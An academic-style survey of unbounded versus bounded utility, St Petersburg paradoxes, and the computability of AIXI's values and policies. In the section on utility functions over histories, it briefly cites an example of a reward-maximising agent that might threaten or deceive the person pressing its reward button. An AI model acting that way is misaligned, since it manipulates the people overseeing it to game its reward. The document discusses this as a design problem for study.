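Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She values a ticket for the St Petersburg game at more than any finite sum, because a version that stops after n flips is already worth n dollars. Yet the ticket always pays a finite sum, so if anything is worth more to her than every finite sum (true love, perhaps), she would rather keep it than swap it for the ticket. No outcome is therefore worth exactly as much as the ticket, and allowing infinite utilities doesn't help.

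Lin's preferences also violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into a finite or countably infinite list of events, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, the principle requires it to be at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better given at least one event, it must be strictly better overall. For finite lists, this is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is central to the standard theory of expected utility.

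Suppose a red ticket and a blue ticket depend on separate coins. If Lin learned what the red ticket pays, she would prefer the blue one, because the red ticket would then be worth only a finite sum. She would prefer the blue ticket whatever the red one paid, so the principle requires her to prefer it now. The same argument with the tickets swapped requires her to prefer the red one, which is a contradiction.

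Violating the principle can cost Lin money. Suppose she owns the red ticket, and someone across town offers to trade her the blue ticket plus $100 for it. The round trip costs only $50, so she goes. Before trading, she learns that the blue ticket pays $16. She now prefers her own ticket to $116, so she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever the blue ticket paid, so she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed home. Foreseeing her later choices doesn't always prevent a loss. In a variant, she pays $50 to avoid finding out what the red ticket pays, because she knows that if she found out, she would give it up and pay $100 for the blue one.

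Lin could resolve in advance to stick to her plan, or deny that her choices at different times have to be consistent. Russell and Isaacs reply that someone who violates Savage's principle for finite lists could offer the same defences. This seems right, so anyone who accepts the standard theory because of arguments like these has the same reason to object to Lin's preferences.

Bounded utility satisfies the principle, but it isn't the only kind that does. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who chooses whichever option gives her the higher probability of going to the aquarium, and considers the probability of going to the park only to break ties. The aquarium is infinitely better than the park for her, yet her preferences violate nothing. What the principle does rule out is an infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. (Y is at least twice as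 good as X, relative to a baseline Z, if an even chance of Y or Z is at least as good as X.)

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that all complete and transitive preferences satisfying the lottery version of the principle work much like Maggie's. Each outcome has a list of bounded numbers, possibly infinite. The agent compares options by the average of the first number and moves down the list only if they tie. Under a universal prior, the agent would almost always behave as if the first number were its whole utility, because two options that lead to different outcomes in infinitely many worlds will rarely tie exactly.

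### Two impossibility theorems

Russell and Isaacs assume that Lin can compare any two options. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, doesn't need this assumption, or even transitivity. He proves that no preference relation over lotteries has all three of the following properties:

- Antisymmetry: it is never the case that A is worse than B and B is worse than A.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes $X_0, X_1, X_2, X_4, X_8$ and so on, such that $X_0$ is worse than an even chance of $X_0$ or $X_1$, $X_1$ is worse than an even chance of $X_0$ or $X_2$, $X_2$ is worse than an even chance of $X_0$ or $X_4$, and so on.
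- Dominance: if each lottery $A_i$ is worse than the lottery $B_i$, then a mixture of the $A_i$ is worse than the mixture of the $B_i$ with the same probabilities.

For the proof, consider the lottery

$$X_\infty = \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac14 X_1 + \tfrac18 X_2 + \tfrac1{16} X_4 + \cdots$$

We replace every outcome of $X_\infty$ with the better gamble given by the second property. By Dominance, the new lottery is better than $X_\infty$. Each replacement gives $X_0$ half the time, so the total probability of $X_0$ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. The probability of $X_1$ is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the probability of $X_2$ is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in $X_\infty$, so $X_\infty$ is worse than itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

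One response is to give up Dominance and treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because the agent then wouldn't care about doubling the probability of every good world. If there are also arbitrarily bad outcomes, even Weak Dominance fails. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise with "worse" in place of "better".

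For example, suppose a lottery has utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair 1 with −3 and 9 with −27, every pair has a negative average, so the lottery must be worse than an outcome of utility 0. If we leave the 1 alone and pair −3 with 9 and −27 with 81, every group has a positive average, so the lottery must be better than 0. Regrouping the worlds $A_m$ and $B_m$ caused the same problem.

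Ignoring small probabilities would avoid these lotteries but violate even the finite version of Dominance. Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. An activity has a thousand equally likely variants, each with a one in 100,000 chance of its own kind of disaster. The agent refuses every variant when it knows which one it faces. But if it doesn't know, each disaster has a probability of one in 100 million, so it ignores them all and accepts.

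Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities should stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, though he doesn't yet have a replacement for them.

### Can the agent avoid infinite gambles?

The theorems need lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers a St Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) answers that the expected utility is infinite even if the probability of payment falls towards zero as the prize grows, as long as it falls slowly enough.

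We could also allow unbounded utility but consider only lotteries whose expected utility is finite. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends Savage's theory this way with a condition called truncation-continuity. His version covers normal distributions, which have no largest value but have a finite mean. *Utility need not be bounded* also proposes revising Savage's axioms to permit unbounded utility.

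These theories don't help an agent with a universal prior, because for every unbounded computable utility function, the prior already assigns positive probability to some St Petersburg game.

Some readers of Christiano's post suggested that an agent should consider only finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano doubts that this keeps the spirit of unbounded utility, because if a person might face infinitely many different decisions during their life, their parents' decisions about how to raise them have infinitely many possible outcomes.

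### Ranking without averages

A defender of unbounded utility therefore has to give up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Goodsell does so, but keeps Savage's finite version of it, the requirement that any two prospects be comparable, and stochastic dominance (explained below). He proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility. But his theory leaves many comparisons open. It doesn't even imply that a gamble with infinitely many outcomes and a finite expected utility is worth that expected utility.

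*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) presents the claim in its title as a theorem. This would count against Goodsell's approach only if the theorem's assumptions are reasonable for infinite gambles, and the dispute is about assumptions of this kind.

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. The sweetened St Petersburg game dominates the original. Two St Petersburg tickets that use different coins give the same probabilities, so they are equally good. But dominance alone can't rank a sure gain of 1 against an even chance of 3 or nothing, because the sure gain is more likely to reach 1 and the gamble is more likely to reach 3.

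Stochastic dominance can rank more options if the agent is also uncertain about how much value exists elsewhere. Consider a sure gain of 1 unit and a gamble with an equal chance of gaining 3 units or nothing. The gamble dominates if this background value is independent of the choice and its probability density changes by less than a factor of two over any three units. For any target total, winning the gamble succeeds where the sure gain would fail if the background falls short of the target by between 1 and 3 units. Losing the gamble fails where the sure gain would succeed if the shortfall is 1 unit or less. The first range is twice as wide, so the limit on the density makes the background more likely to fall in it. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble is more likely than the sure gain to reach the target.

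Christian Tarsney develops this idea in *Exceeding Expectations*. The idea doesn't extend to every long shot. If at least 4% of the background's probability lies within some range one unit wide, a gamble with less than a 4% chance of winning can't dominate a sure gain of 1, however large its prize. So stochastic dominance allows the agent to pay the mugger but doesn't require it.

Stochastic dominance also conflicts with valuing differences between gambles. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that an agent that coherently values differences between St Petersburg gambles can't be indifferent between all gambles with the same probabilities and prizes.

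For example, let X be the prize in a St Petersburg game, and flip one more coin. The first gamble pays 2 on heads and 2X on tails, and the second pays 2X on heads and 2 on tails. Each has the same probabilities as X, with a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on. But together they always pay 2 + 2X, so their differences from X always add up to 2. If the agent valued each difference at zero, it would have to value a sure gain of 2 at zero. Goodsell thinks that giving up indifference between equivalent gambles is probably not worth it.

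Another approach is to cap all utilities at some level n, compare the resulting averages, and choose the option that stays ahead for all large n. This correctly ranks the sweetened game above the original. Under a universal prior, though, the ranking can depend entirely on the reference machine. Suppose that utility is never negative and that a and b are untested inputs. Given any universal machine, we can build another that gives most of the weight to copies of the first machine's programs, altered only to return an output of utility 0 on a. The original programs keep a small share of the weight, so the new machine is still universal.

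On the original machine, the probabilities that a and b exceed a given level differ by at most a constant factor, because a short instruction can swap the two inputs. If the original programs' share is small enough, b therefore has the higher capped average at every large cap on the new machine. Altering the outputs on b instead would put a ahead. Testing other inputs doesn't help, because each altered copy fits the results as well as its original. Even if choosing b brings some finite loss of utility, b still comes out ahead at large enough caps, because the gap between the capped averages grows without limit and eventually exceeds that loss.

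### What a bound costs

A bounded utility avoids all of these problems, but an agent close to the bound has almost nothing left to gain. Suppose the utility of a world with N happy lives is $1 - 2^{-N/10^{10}}$. In a world with one person, that person's life adds about $7 \times 10^{-11}$. If a chocolate bar improves that life by a millionth, the bar is worth about $7 \times 10^{-17}$. In a world where 600 billion people already have happy lives, all further lives together can add less than $10^{-18}$.

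Goodsell uses a case like this, based on an argument by Vann McGee, to defend unbounded utility. A coin decides which of the two worlds exists. The agent can either give the solitary person the chocolate bar if the first world exists or save 59 trillion additional people if the second does. With this utility, the agent chooses the chocolate, which Goodsell finds ridiculous. Any other formula that puts an upper limit on the value of extra lives gives the same result with different numbers.

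Another of his examples seems weaker. Most people would prefer an even chance of saving everyone in some fairly small group to saving one member for sure. With enough such groups, an agent with bounded utility would rather save one person from each than flip a single coin to decide whether everyone in all the groups is saved. But a person might reasonably be more cautious when everyone's life depends on one coin.

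Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about enormous stakes, citing an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Even so, they see nothing wrong with a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of extending his life, provided the extension is long enough. Such preferences lead to St Petersburg gambles and all the problems Lin describes. Russell and Isaacs admit they aren't sure what to think.

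The numerical value of the bound is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. But someone who accepts a bound still has to decide how quickly utility approaches it. For example, if the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + s), they have to choose s, the number of lives at which utility reaches half its limit. Suppose five dollars could otherwise do as much good as saving a thousandth of a life.

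| s | Chance of saving $10^{20}$ lives that is as good as saving $10^{10}$ for sure | Chance that the mugger is honest above which he can get five dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{10}$ | about 1/2 | about $10^{-13}$ |
| $10^{20}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | about $10^{-23}$ |

Both versions of the utility are higher when more lives are saved, and no observation can show which one is right. The agent's designer has to choose s by deciding which risks are worth taking. A smaller s protects the agent better against muggers but also makes it indifferent to large gains sooner.

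## How hard is it to compute values and best actions when rewards are bounded?

If rewards are bounded and discounted, every policy has a finite value under a universal prior, but that value may still be uncomputable, like the halting probability. In 2015, Leike and Hutter worked out how far AIXI's values and actions are from being computable, and they revised their results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017). How far they are depends on how the agent values futures that come to an end, and on whether it needs the best action or only a nearly optimal one.

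### Counting quantifiers

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank unanswerable questions. Each question consists of a series of quantifiers ("there is a number" or "for every number") followed by a condition that a program can check. A question's level is its number of quantifier blocks, where a block is a run of quantifiers of the same kind. Σ questions start with "there is" and Π questions with "for every".

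| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is a t | Does program n stop on input 0? (It stops within t steps.) |
| Π1 | for every t | Does program n run forever on input 0? |
| Σ2 | there is an m such that for every x above m and every t | Does program n stop on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π2 | for every x there is a t | Does program n stop on every input? |
| Σ3 | there is an m such that for every x above m there is a t | Does program n stop on all but finitely many inputs? |
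| Π3 | for every m there is an x above m such that for every t | Does program n run forever on infinitely many inputs? |

Two quantifiers of the same kind in a row count once, because a single number can encode a pair.

We can confirm a "yes" to the Σ1 question by running the program until it stops. Running the program can't confirm either answer to the Π2 question, because a program that has stopped on the first billion inputs may still run forever on the next, and one that seems stuck on some input may only need more time.

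A question is Δn if we can write it both as a Σn question and as a Πn question. The Δ1 questions are those a program can decide, such as whether program n stops within a million steps. The Δ2 questions are those a program can answer in the limit, such as whether program a stops while program b runs forever. We can guess "no" at first, switch to "yes" when a stops, and switch back for good if b stops. The guess changes at most twice, but we may never learn whether the last change has happened.

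We can also describe the levels using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops. A program with this oracle can decide every Δ2 question and can confirm any "yes" answer to a Σ2 question. Each further level needs a stronger oracle.

We classify a real-valued function f by how hard it is to tell whether f(x) is above or below a given fraction q. If "is f(x) above q?" is a Σ1 question, f is lower semicomputable. If "is f(x) below q?" is Σ1, f is upper semicomputable. If "is f(x) below q?" is Σ2, f is a Π2 function, and a program with a halting oracle could approximate it from above.

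### What AIXI calculates

Leike and Hutter make three assumptions:

- Every reward is between 0 and 1.
- The reward at step t counts with a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$. These weights have a finite sum, and a program can approximate them from below.
- There are finitely many actions and finitely many percepts.

Under these assumptions, every environment has an optimal policy, one with the highest possible value after every history.

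For a history h, let ν(h) be the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts in h if the agent takes the actions in h. AIXI uses the mixture

$$\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable environments and w(ν) is the weight of ν under the universal prior. Like Solomonoff's prior M, ξ is lower semicomputable. This depends on how we represent an environment. If each environment were instead a lower semicomputable rule for the probability of the next percept given the history, the mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable.

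AIXI then plans ahead by averaging over the percepts that might follow each action, assuming that it will choose the best action after each of them, and so on into the future. It doesn't need a separate rule for exploration. Suppose that action α always pays 0.6, and that the agent believes action β always pays 1 with probability 1/4 and always pays 0 with probability 3/4. If the agent tries β once, it finds out which is true and can return to α if β pays 0. With weights proportional to $0.99^t$, scaled to add up to 1, trying β first is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 0.70, which is more than the 0.6 from always choosing α, so the agent explores. With weights of $2^{-t}$, trying β first is worth only 0.475, so the agent stays with α.

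### Two ways to count rewards from futures that end

Some environments in the mixture stop producing percepts after a while, and there are two ways to treat the rewards that the agent received before that. For a policy π, let ν(e₁…eₜ) be the probability of the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent follows π, and let Γ be the sum of all the weights $\gamma_t$. The recursive value is

$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{e_1 \ldots e_t} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu(e_1 \ldots e_t),$$

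and the iterative value is

$$W = \frac{1}{\Gamma} \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_1 \ldots e_m} \nu(e_1 \ldots e_m)\,(\gamma_1 r_1 + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m).$$

(The 2015 paper swaps V and W.) V multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it. W multiplies the total reward over m steps by the probability of a future that lasts at least m steps, and then lets m grow. So V counts every reward the agent receives, while W counts only rewards in futures that never end. After some history, both formulas use conditional probabilities and divide by the sum of the remaining weights.

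Hutter originally defined AIXI with the iterative value. Game-playing programs look m moves ahead and score the result, and the iterative value is a natural adaptation of this search. The recursive value is called recursive because we can calculate it from the next reward and the value of what follows. The two values are equal if the environment is certain to continue forever.

When the environment can end, the iterative value can lead to strange choices. In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Here are the values for ε = 0.01 and weights of $2^{-t}$.

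| First action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0 |
| β | 0.005 | 0.005 |

An agent that uses the iterative value chooses β and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had. Making ε smaller brings the loss as close to 100% as we like.

The recursive value accounts for the risk that the environment ends. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with a safe action and a risky one. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while the risky one gives 1 but has an even chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. With weights of $2^{-t}$, always choosing the safe action has a recursive value of 1/2, and always choosing the risky one has a recursive value of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. The iterative value of the risky policy is 0, because the environment is certain to end. If the safe action gave only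 0.3, the risky policy would have the higher recursive value, but the safe policy would have the higher iterative value for any positive safe reward.

Leike and Hutter don't take a position on whether an agent should believe that its world may end. Another reason they prefer the recursive value is that it is easier to compute.

### Why the iterative value is a Π2 function

The following environment shows how hard the iterative value can be to compute. At step t, it runs program n on input t, waits for the program to stop, and then gives a reward of 1. The agent's actions make no difference. If program n stops on every input, both values are 1. If it stops on inputs 1 to 9 but never on input 10, then with weights of $2^{-t}$ the recursive value is $1 - 2^{-9}$, or about 0.998, while the iterative value is 0.

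We can approximate the recursive value from below by adding $2^{-t}$ each time a reward arrives. The iterative value is 1 if program n stops on every input and 0 otherwise, so computing it means answering the Π2 question in the table. No program can take n and output guesses that converge to the right answer for every n, so the iterative value is not limit computable in general.

It is never harder than Π2, though. Let f(m) be the highest expected total reward over the next m steps, counting only futures that last that long. For each m, f(m) is built from finitely many lower semicomputable numbers by taking maxima and sums with nonnegative coefficients, so a program can approximate it from below. But f(m) can fall as m grows. In the example with α and β, f(1) is 0.5 because the best action is α, while f(2) is only 0.005 because α's future has ended.

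Suppose we want to know whether the highest iterative value after a history h is below a positive fraction q. Multiplying by the denominators turns this into the question of whether the limit of f(m) is below T, where T is q times ν(h) times the sum of the remaining weights. A program can approximate T from below as well. The limit is below T if and only if there are a fraction s, a stage ℓ and a step $m_0$ such that:

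- the estimate of T at stage ℓ is greater than s, and
- for every $m \ge m_0$ and every stage k, the estimate of f(m) at stage k is at most s.

The conditions consist of one block of "there is" quantifiers followed by one block of "for every" quantifiers, so this is a Σ2 question. The iterative value is therefore a Π2 function by the definition above.

We need s because f(m) might rise towards T without reaching it, in which case every f(m) would be below T but their limit would not. Manlio Valenti found a problem in the 2015 proof, and Leike and Hutter corrected it in the later version. One line of the corrected proof still compares f(m) directly with T, but putting s between them fixes this.

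The same difficulty occurs in prediction. Counting only the programs that print forever would remove the missing probability from M, but it would make M harder to compute. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that this version of the prior is a Π2 function and, for some universal machines, isn't limit computable. One can prove this with a universal machine that includes, for each n, a program that prints a string identifying n and then prints another 0 each time program n stops on the next input. This program prints forever only if program n stops on every input. A better way to remove the missing probability is to rescale the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1, which keeps the prior limit computable.

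### Why the recursive value is limit computable

Let g(m) be the highest expected total reward over the next m steps, counting every reward the agent receives. The highest recursive value after a history h is then

$$V^*(h) = \frac{\lim_{m \to \infty} g(m)}{\nu(h) \times (\text{the sum of the remaining weights})}.$$

A program can approximate it as follows:

1. For each m, the program approximates g(m) from below, as it did for f(m).
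2. It does this for more and more values of m at once and keeps the highest estimate so far. Unlike f(m), g(m) never falls as m grows, because later rewards can only add to the total. No estimate can therefore exceed the limit, and the highest estimate converges to it.
3. The program approximates the denominator from below at the same time, and divides the first estimate by the second. The denominator is positive for any history that can occur, so the ratio converges to the value.

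As with the predictions of M, the ratio can go up and down before it settles, so the value is limit computable but this method doesn't approximate it from below.

Leike and Hutter's first two steps rely on rewards being nonnegative. If a reward were −1, a higher estimate of its probability would lower the estimate of the expected reward, so the first step would fail. The second would fail because looking further ahead could lower the total.

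But the recursive value is limit computable even if some of the bounded rewards are negative. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, those after step m can change the expected total by at most the sum of the weights after step m, which tends to zero. With a halting oracle, a program could find an m large enough for any desired precision and calculate all the probabilities up to that step. Anything that a program can calculate with a halting oracle is limit computable. This argument fails for the iterative value, because if a future ends after step m, W also leaves out the rewards from before that step.

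We can't always avoid negative rewards by adding a constant to all of them. If the environment ends, the agent receives nothing afterwards, not even the constant. Adding 1 to rewards between −1 and 0 could therefore change the best action from ending the environment to keeping it going.

### The cost of breaking ties

Knowing the value of every action to any precision isn't always enough to choose the best one. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action β gives 1 until a certain program stops and 0 from then on. With weights of $2^{-t}$, α has value 1, and β has value $1 - 2^{-T}$ if the program stops after T steps. If the program runs forever, both have value 1. We can calculate both values to a million digits without learning whether they are equal.

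In a tie, either action is fine, but the policy still has to pick one. A policy that picks β in ties must choose β exactly when the program runs forever, so computing it requires solving the halting problem.

At every level, the policy can likewise be one level higher than the values. Suppose that the values are at level Δn and that the agent breaks ties using a fixed order of actions. An action a is then the right choice if its value is strictly greater than that of every action that comes before a in that order, and at least as great as that of every other action. The first condition is a Σn question and the second is a Πn question, so together they form a Δ(n+1) question. The recursive value is Δ2, so its exact best actions are at Δ3. The iterative value is a Π2 function and therefore at Δ3, so its best actions are at Δ4.

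Leike and Hutter give an environment in which this extra level is necessary. Its first observations encode a number n, and the agent then chooses between two actions, α and β. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If the agent chooses α, the environment draws an input i at random, giving every input a positive probability. If program n stops on i, α gives the same rewards as β, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions are tied only if program n stops on every input, so an agent that prefers α in ties has to answer a Π2 question.

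However, β is always one of the best actions in this environment, so an agent that breaks ties in favor of β has a simple computable policy. The example shows that a particular tie-breaking rule can be very hard to follow, but not that every optimal policy is hard to compute.

### Accepting a small loss

An agent can avoid this extra level by accepting an action slightly worse than the best. A policy is ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the highest possible value.

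Suppose the agent tolerates a loss of η at some step. A program can run the estimates of all the actions' values in parallel and keep its current choice until another action's estimate is more than η/2 higher. Eventually all the estimates are within η/8 of the true values. From then on, every change raises the true value of the chosen action by more than η/4. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the choice can change at most 4/η more times. The final choice is at most 3η/4 worse than the best action, even if there is an exact tie. This argument only requires that the estimates converge, so with the recursive value, AIXI's choice at each step is limit computable up to a loss of η.

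Small losses can add up if the tolerance is the same at every step. Suppose that α always pays 1 and β always pays 0, that neither affects the future, and that the weights are proportional to $0.99^t$. After any history, choosing β once lowers the value by only 0.01. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.02 at each step could choose β every time and never receive a reward. Leike and Hutter's proof uses a fixed tolerance, but they point out that the tolerance can shrink over time at any computable rate. If it is $\varepsilon/2^t$ at step t, the total loss stays below ε.

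The main positive result of the 2015 paper is that, for every universal machine and every ε > 0, there is a limit computable policy that is ε-optimal for AIXI with the recursive value.

A program can compute an ε-optimal policy if the agent knows its environment, the environment is computable and certain to continue forever, and the weights are computable. The program only has to look far enough ahead that the remaining weights are negligible. For ε = 0.01, it can ignore all later steps once their weights add up to at most 0.005 of the total. With weights of $2^{-t}$, this means looking 8 steps ahead. If there are two actions and four percepts, there are about 17 million histories of that length. With weights proportional to $0.99^t$, the program has to look 528 steps ahead, and the number of histories has 477 digits, so the computation can be far beyond any real computer.

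Because the environment never ends, the probabilities of all percept strings of a given length add up to 1. A program can therefore raise its estimates from below until their total exceeds 0.999, at which point none of them can be more than 0.001 too low. If the environment could end, the total could fall short of 1 by an unknown amount, and the program would have no way to determine when to stop.

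### No version of AIXI is computable

Exact ties are not the only obstacle. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no computable policy, whatever the universal machine and however the agent breaks ties. (They assume that the weights never run out, so rewards always matter.)

Suppose a computable policy π is optimal under the mixture ξ. Consider an environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as every action agrees with π. Once an action differs from π, μ gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later step. A program for μ can run π to check the agent's actions, so μ is computable and has a positive weight w(μ) in the mixture.

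An agent that follows π in μ sees only zeros. Let $\xi_t$ be the probability that ξ gives to the first t zeros, given the actions that π chooses. This probability can't rise as t grows, and it can't fall below w(μ), because μ gives these zeros probability 1, so it converges to some positive number c. After t zeros, the probability of k more zeros under ξ is at least $c/\xi_t$ for every k, and this bound tends to 1. So the value of continuing to follow π is at most $1 - c/\xi_t$, which tends to 0.

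But after t zeros the agent still assigns μ probability $w(\mu)/\xi_t$, which is at least w(μ). If the agent now deviates from π, it receives a reward of 1 forever in μ, so the value of deviating is at least w(μ). Once t is large enough, this is more than the value of following π, so π is not optimal. The argument works for both the recursive and the iterative value.

The proof also gives a lower bound on how much a computable policy loses. If the program for π has ℓ bits, the program for μ is longer by a constant d bits, so w(μ) is about $2^{-(\ell+d)}$. After enough zeros, π falls short of the best policy by at least about this much. This bound doesn't rule out a computable policy within a given ε of the best, because $2^{-(\ell+d)}$ may be smaller than ε.

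It does rule out a single program that takes any whole number j and computes a policy within $2^{-j}$ of the best. Describing the j-th policy would take only about 2 log j bits more than describing this program. The environment that rewards deviating from that policy would then have a weight of at least about $2^{-d}/j^2$, for some constant d, and the policy would lose at least about that much. For large j, this loss exceeds the allowed $2^{-j}$. So no universal machine allows a program to compute AIXI's policy to any requested precision.

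For a fixed tolerance, Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result, but only for a specially built machine. They combine an ordinary mixture ξ with an environment ν to form a new mixture, 1/2 ν + 1/8 ξ. The environment ν behaves like ξ until the observations have encoded a number n. Then action α gives reward 1/2 forever, while action β gives reward 1 forever if program n stops and otherwise ends the environment. The ν term puts the right action ahead by at least 1/4, and the ξ term can reduce this lead by at most 1/8. The right action therefore stays ahead by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the best has to choose β exactly when program n stops.

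For the iterative value, β in ν instead gives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as program n stops on one input after another. β is then worth choosing only if program n stops on every input, so any policy within 1/9 of the best has to decide a Π2 question.

### Where AIXI stands in the hierarchy

A policy is Σ1-hard if a program that can look up the policy's choices can answer every Σ1 question, and Π2-hard if such a program can answer every Π2 question. Asterisks mark results that Leike and Hutter prove only for particular universal machines.

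| | Exact best action | Action from an ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Δ2 | computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3, not computable, Σ1-hard* | Δ2, Σ1-hard* |
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ4, not computable, Π2-hard* | Δ3, Π2-hard* |

The abstracts of both papers state that AIXI is not limit computable. For the iterative value, the results in the table prove this on particular machines, because they show Π2-hardness and no limit computable policy can be Π2-hard. For the recursive value, the table shows only Σ1-hardness, which a limit computable policy can have, so AIXI's exact best actions could still turn out to be limit computable.

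The difficulty of computing best actions depends heavily on how often exact ties occur. If there are only finitely many ties, a program can store the right choices in a table, so the ties don't make the best actions harder to compute. Leike and Hutter leave open whether some universal prior gives AIXI with the iterative value infinitely many ties, and whether another gives it only finitely many. They also don't know whether the results for the special machines hold for all universal machines.

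### Guesses with no known stopping time

In his thesis, Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise ordinary programs can't approximate it and it has no practical use. AIXI meets this standard if it uses the recursive value and its actions only need to be within a small tolerance of optimal. For each history, a program can print a preliminary action at any time and revise it later, and after finitely many revisions it settles on a nearly optimal one.

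Some agents that explore more than AIXI are also limit computable. AIXI may never try an action that looks bad under its prior, so it can fail to discover that the action is good. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores for a while whenever it expects to learn enough, and otherwise acts like AIXI. Leike and Hutter replace its exact calculations with approximations and get a limit computable policy. In every computable environment, including those that involve chance, the gap between this policy's value and the best possible value, averaged over time, tends to zero. This requires the agent's planning horizon to grow slowly enough, as it does with weights like $0.99^t$.

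Limit computability doesn't provide a way to know when the answer is final. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the precision of such approximations as "arbitrary but unknown". The program may rank α above β after an hour of calculation, then switch to β a second later when a hypothesis finally produces its next percept.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. If a program could calculate a sufficient waiting time for every history, the agent could wait that long and then act, so its policy would be computable. But on the special machine, no computable policy comes within 1/9 of the best. On every universal machine, a program that calculated the waiting time for any requested tolerance would contradict the result about $2^{-j}$.

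A real agent has to act at some point. If it calculates for an hour before each action, or for any other length of time that a program can compute in advance, the policy it actually follows is computable. The environment μ built from that policy then gives it a reward of 0 at every step, although a single different action would have led to a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

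## Which utility functions on whole histories can an agent maximise?

AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so it has a reason to tamper with whatever supplies them. In 2012, Anja Heinisch described an agent that receives a reward whenever Bob presses a button. A clever enough agent might threaten Bob, deceive him, or get someone else to press it. She proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history. Maximising total reward remains a special case, because the total is a function of the history.

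Heinisch's agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many histories of that length, so the expected utility is finite whatever numbers the utility function assigns. An agent that plans for an unlimited future has to compare infinite histories, and there may be no best policy even if utility is bounded.

### Always better to wait

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* and Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with nearly the same example. At each step, the agent can wait or press a button. If it first presses at step t, its utility is 1 − 1/t, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. If it never presses, its utility is 0. An agent that plans to press would always do better to press one step later. Some policies therefore come as close to a utility of 1 as we like, but none reaches it.

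Mennen points out that an agent can do badly by always taking the action that keeps the highest utilities within reach. Pressing the button at step t gives utility 1 − 1/t, while waiting keeps utilities arbitrarily close to 1 available. The agent therefore waits at every step and gets 0, the utility of never pressing it.

This utility function isn't continuous in the sense defined earlier. The later the agent presses, the longer its history agrees with the history of endless waiting, and the closer its utility gets to 1. But endless waiting has a utility of 0. If it had a utility of 1, the function would be continuous, and waiting forever would be the best policy. Discounting also removes the jump. If pressing at step t is worth $(1 - 1/t) \times 0.99^t$, the best times to press are steps 10 and 11, which tie at about 0.81.

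A bounded, continuous utility always has a best policy. Mennen proves this for deterministic programs, and Wyeth and Hutter get the same conclusion from compactness. We can combine the two arguments as follows:

1. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies agree on the first action. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after the first possible history, and so on through the list of all finite histories. This gives a limit policy p and policies $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ from the sequence that agree with p on more and more histories.
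2. In the world of any single program, $p_n$ and p produce the same history for longer and longer as n grows. By continuity, their utilities in that world get closer and closer.
3. For any ε, we can choose n so large that the two utilities differ by less than ε/2 in all worlds except some with a very small total weight. Since utility is bounded, those exceptions change the average by less than ε/2. The expected utilities of $p_n$ and p therefore differ by less than ε, so p attains the least upper bound.

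In Mennen's version, utility depends on the world's program and the agent's actions, but it must be continuous only in the actions. It can therefore differ sharply between two programs that look the same to the agent, as long as it stays within fixed bounds.

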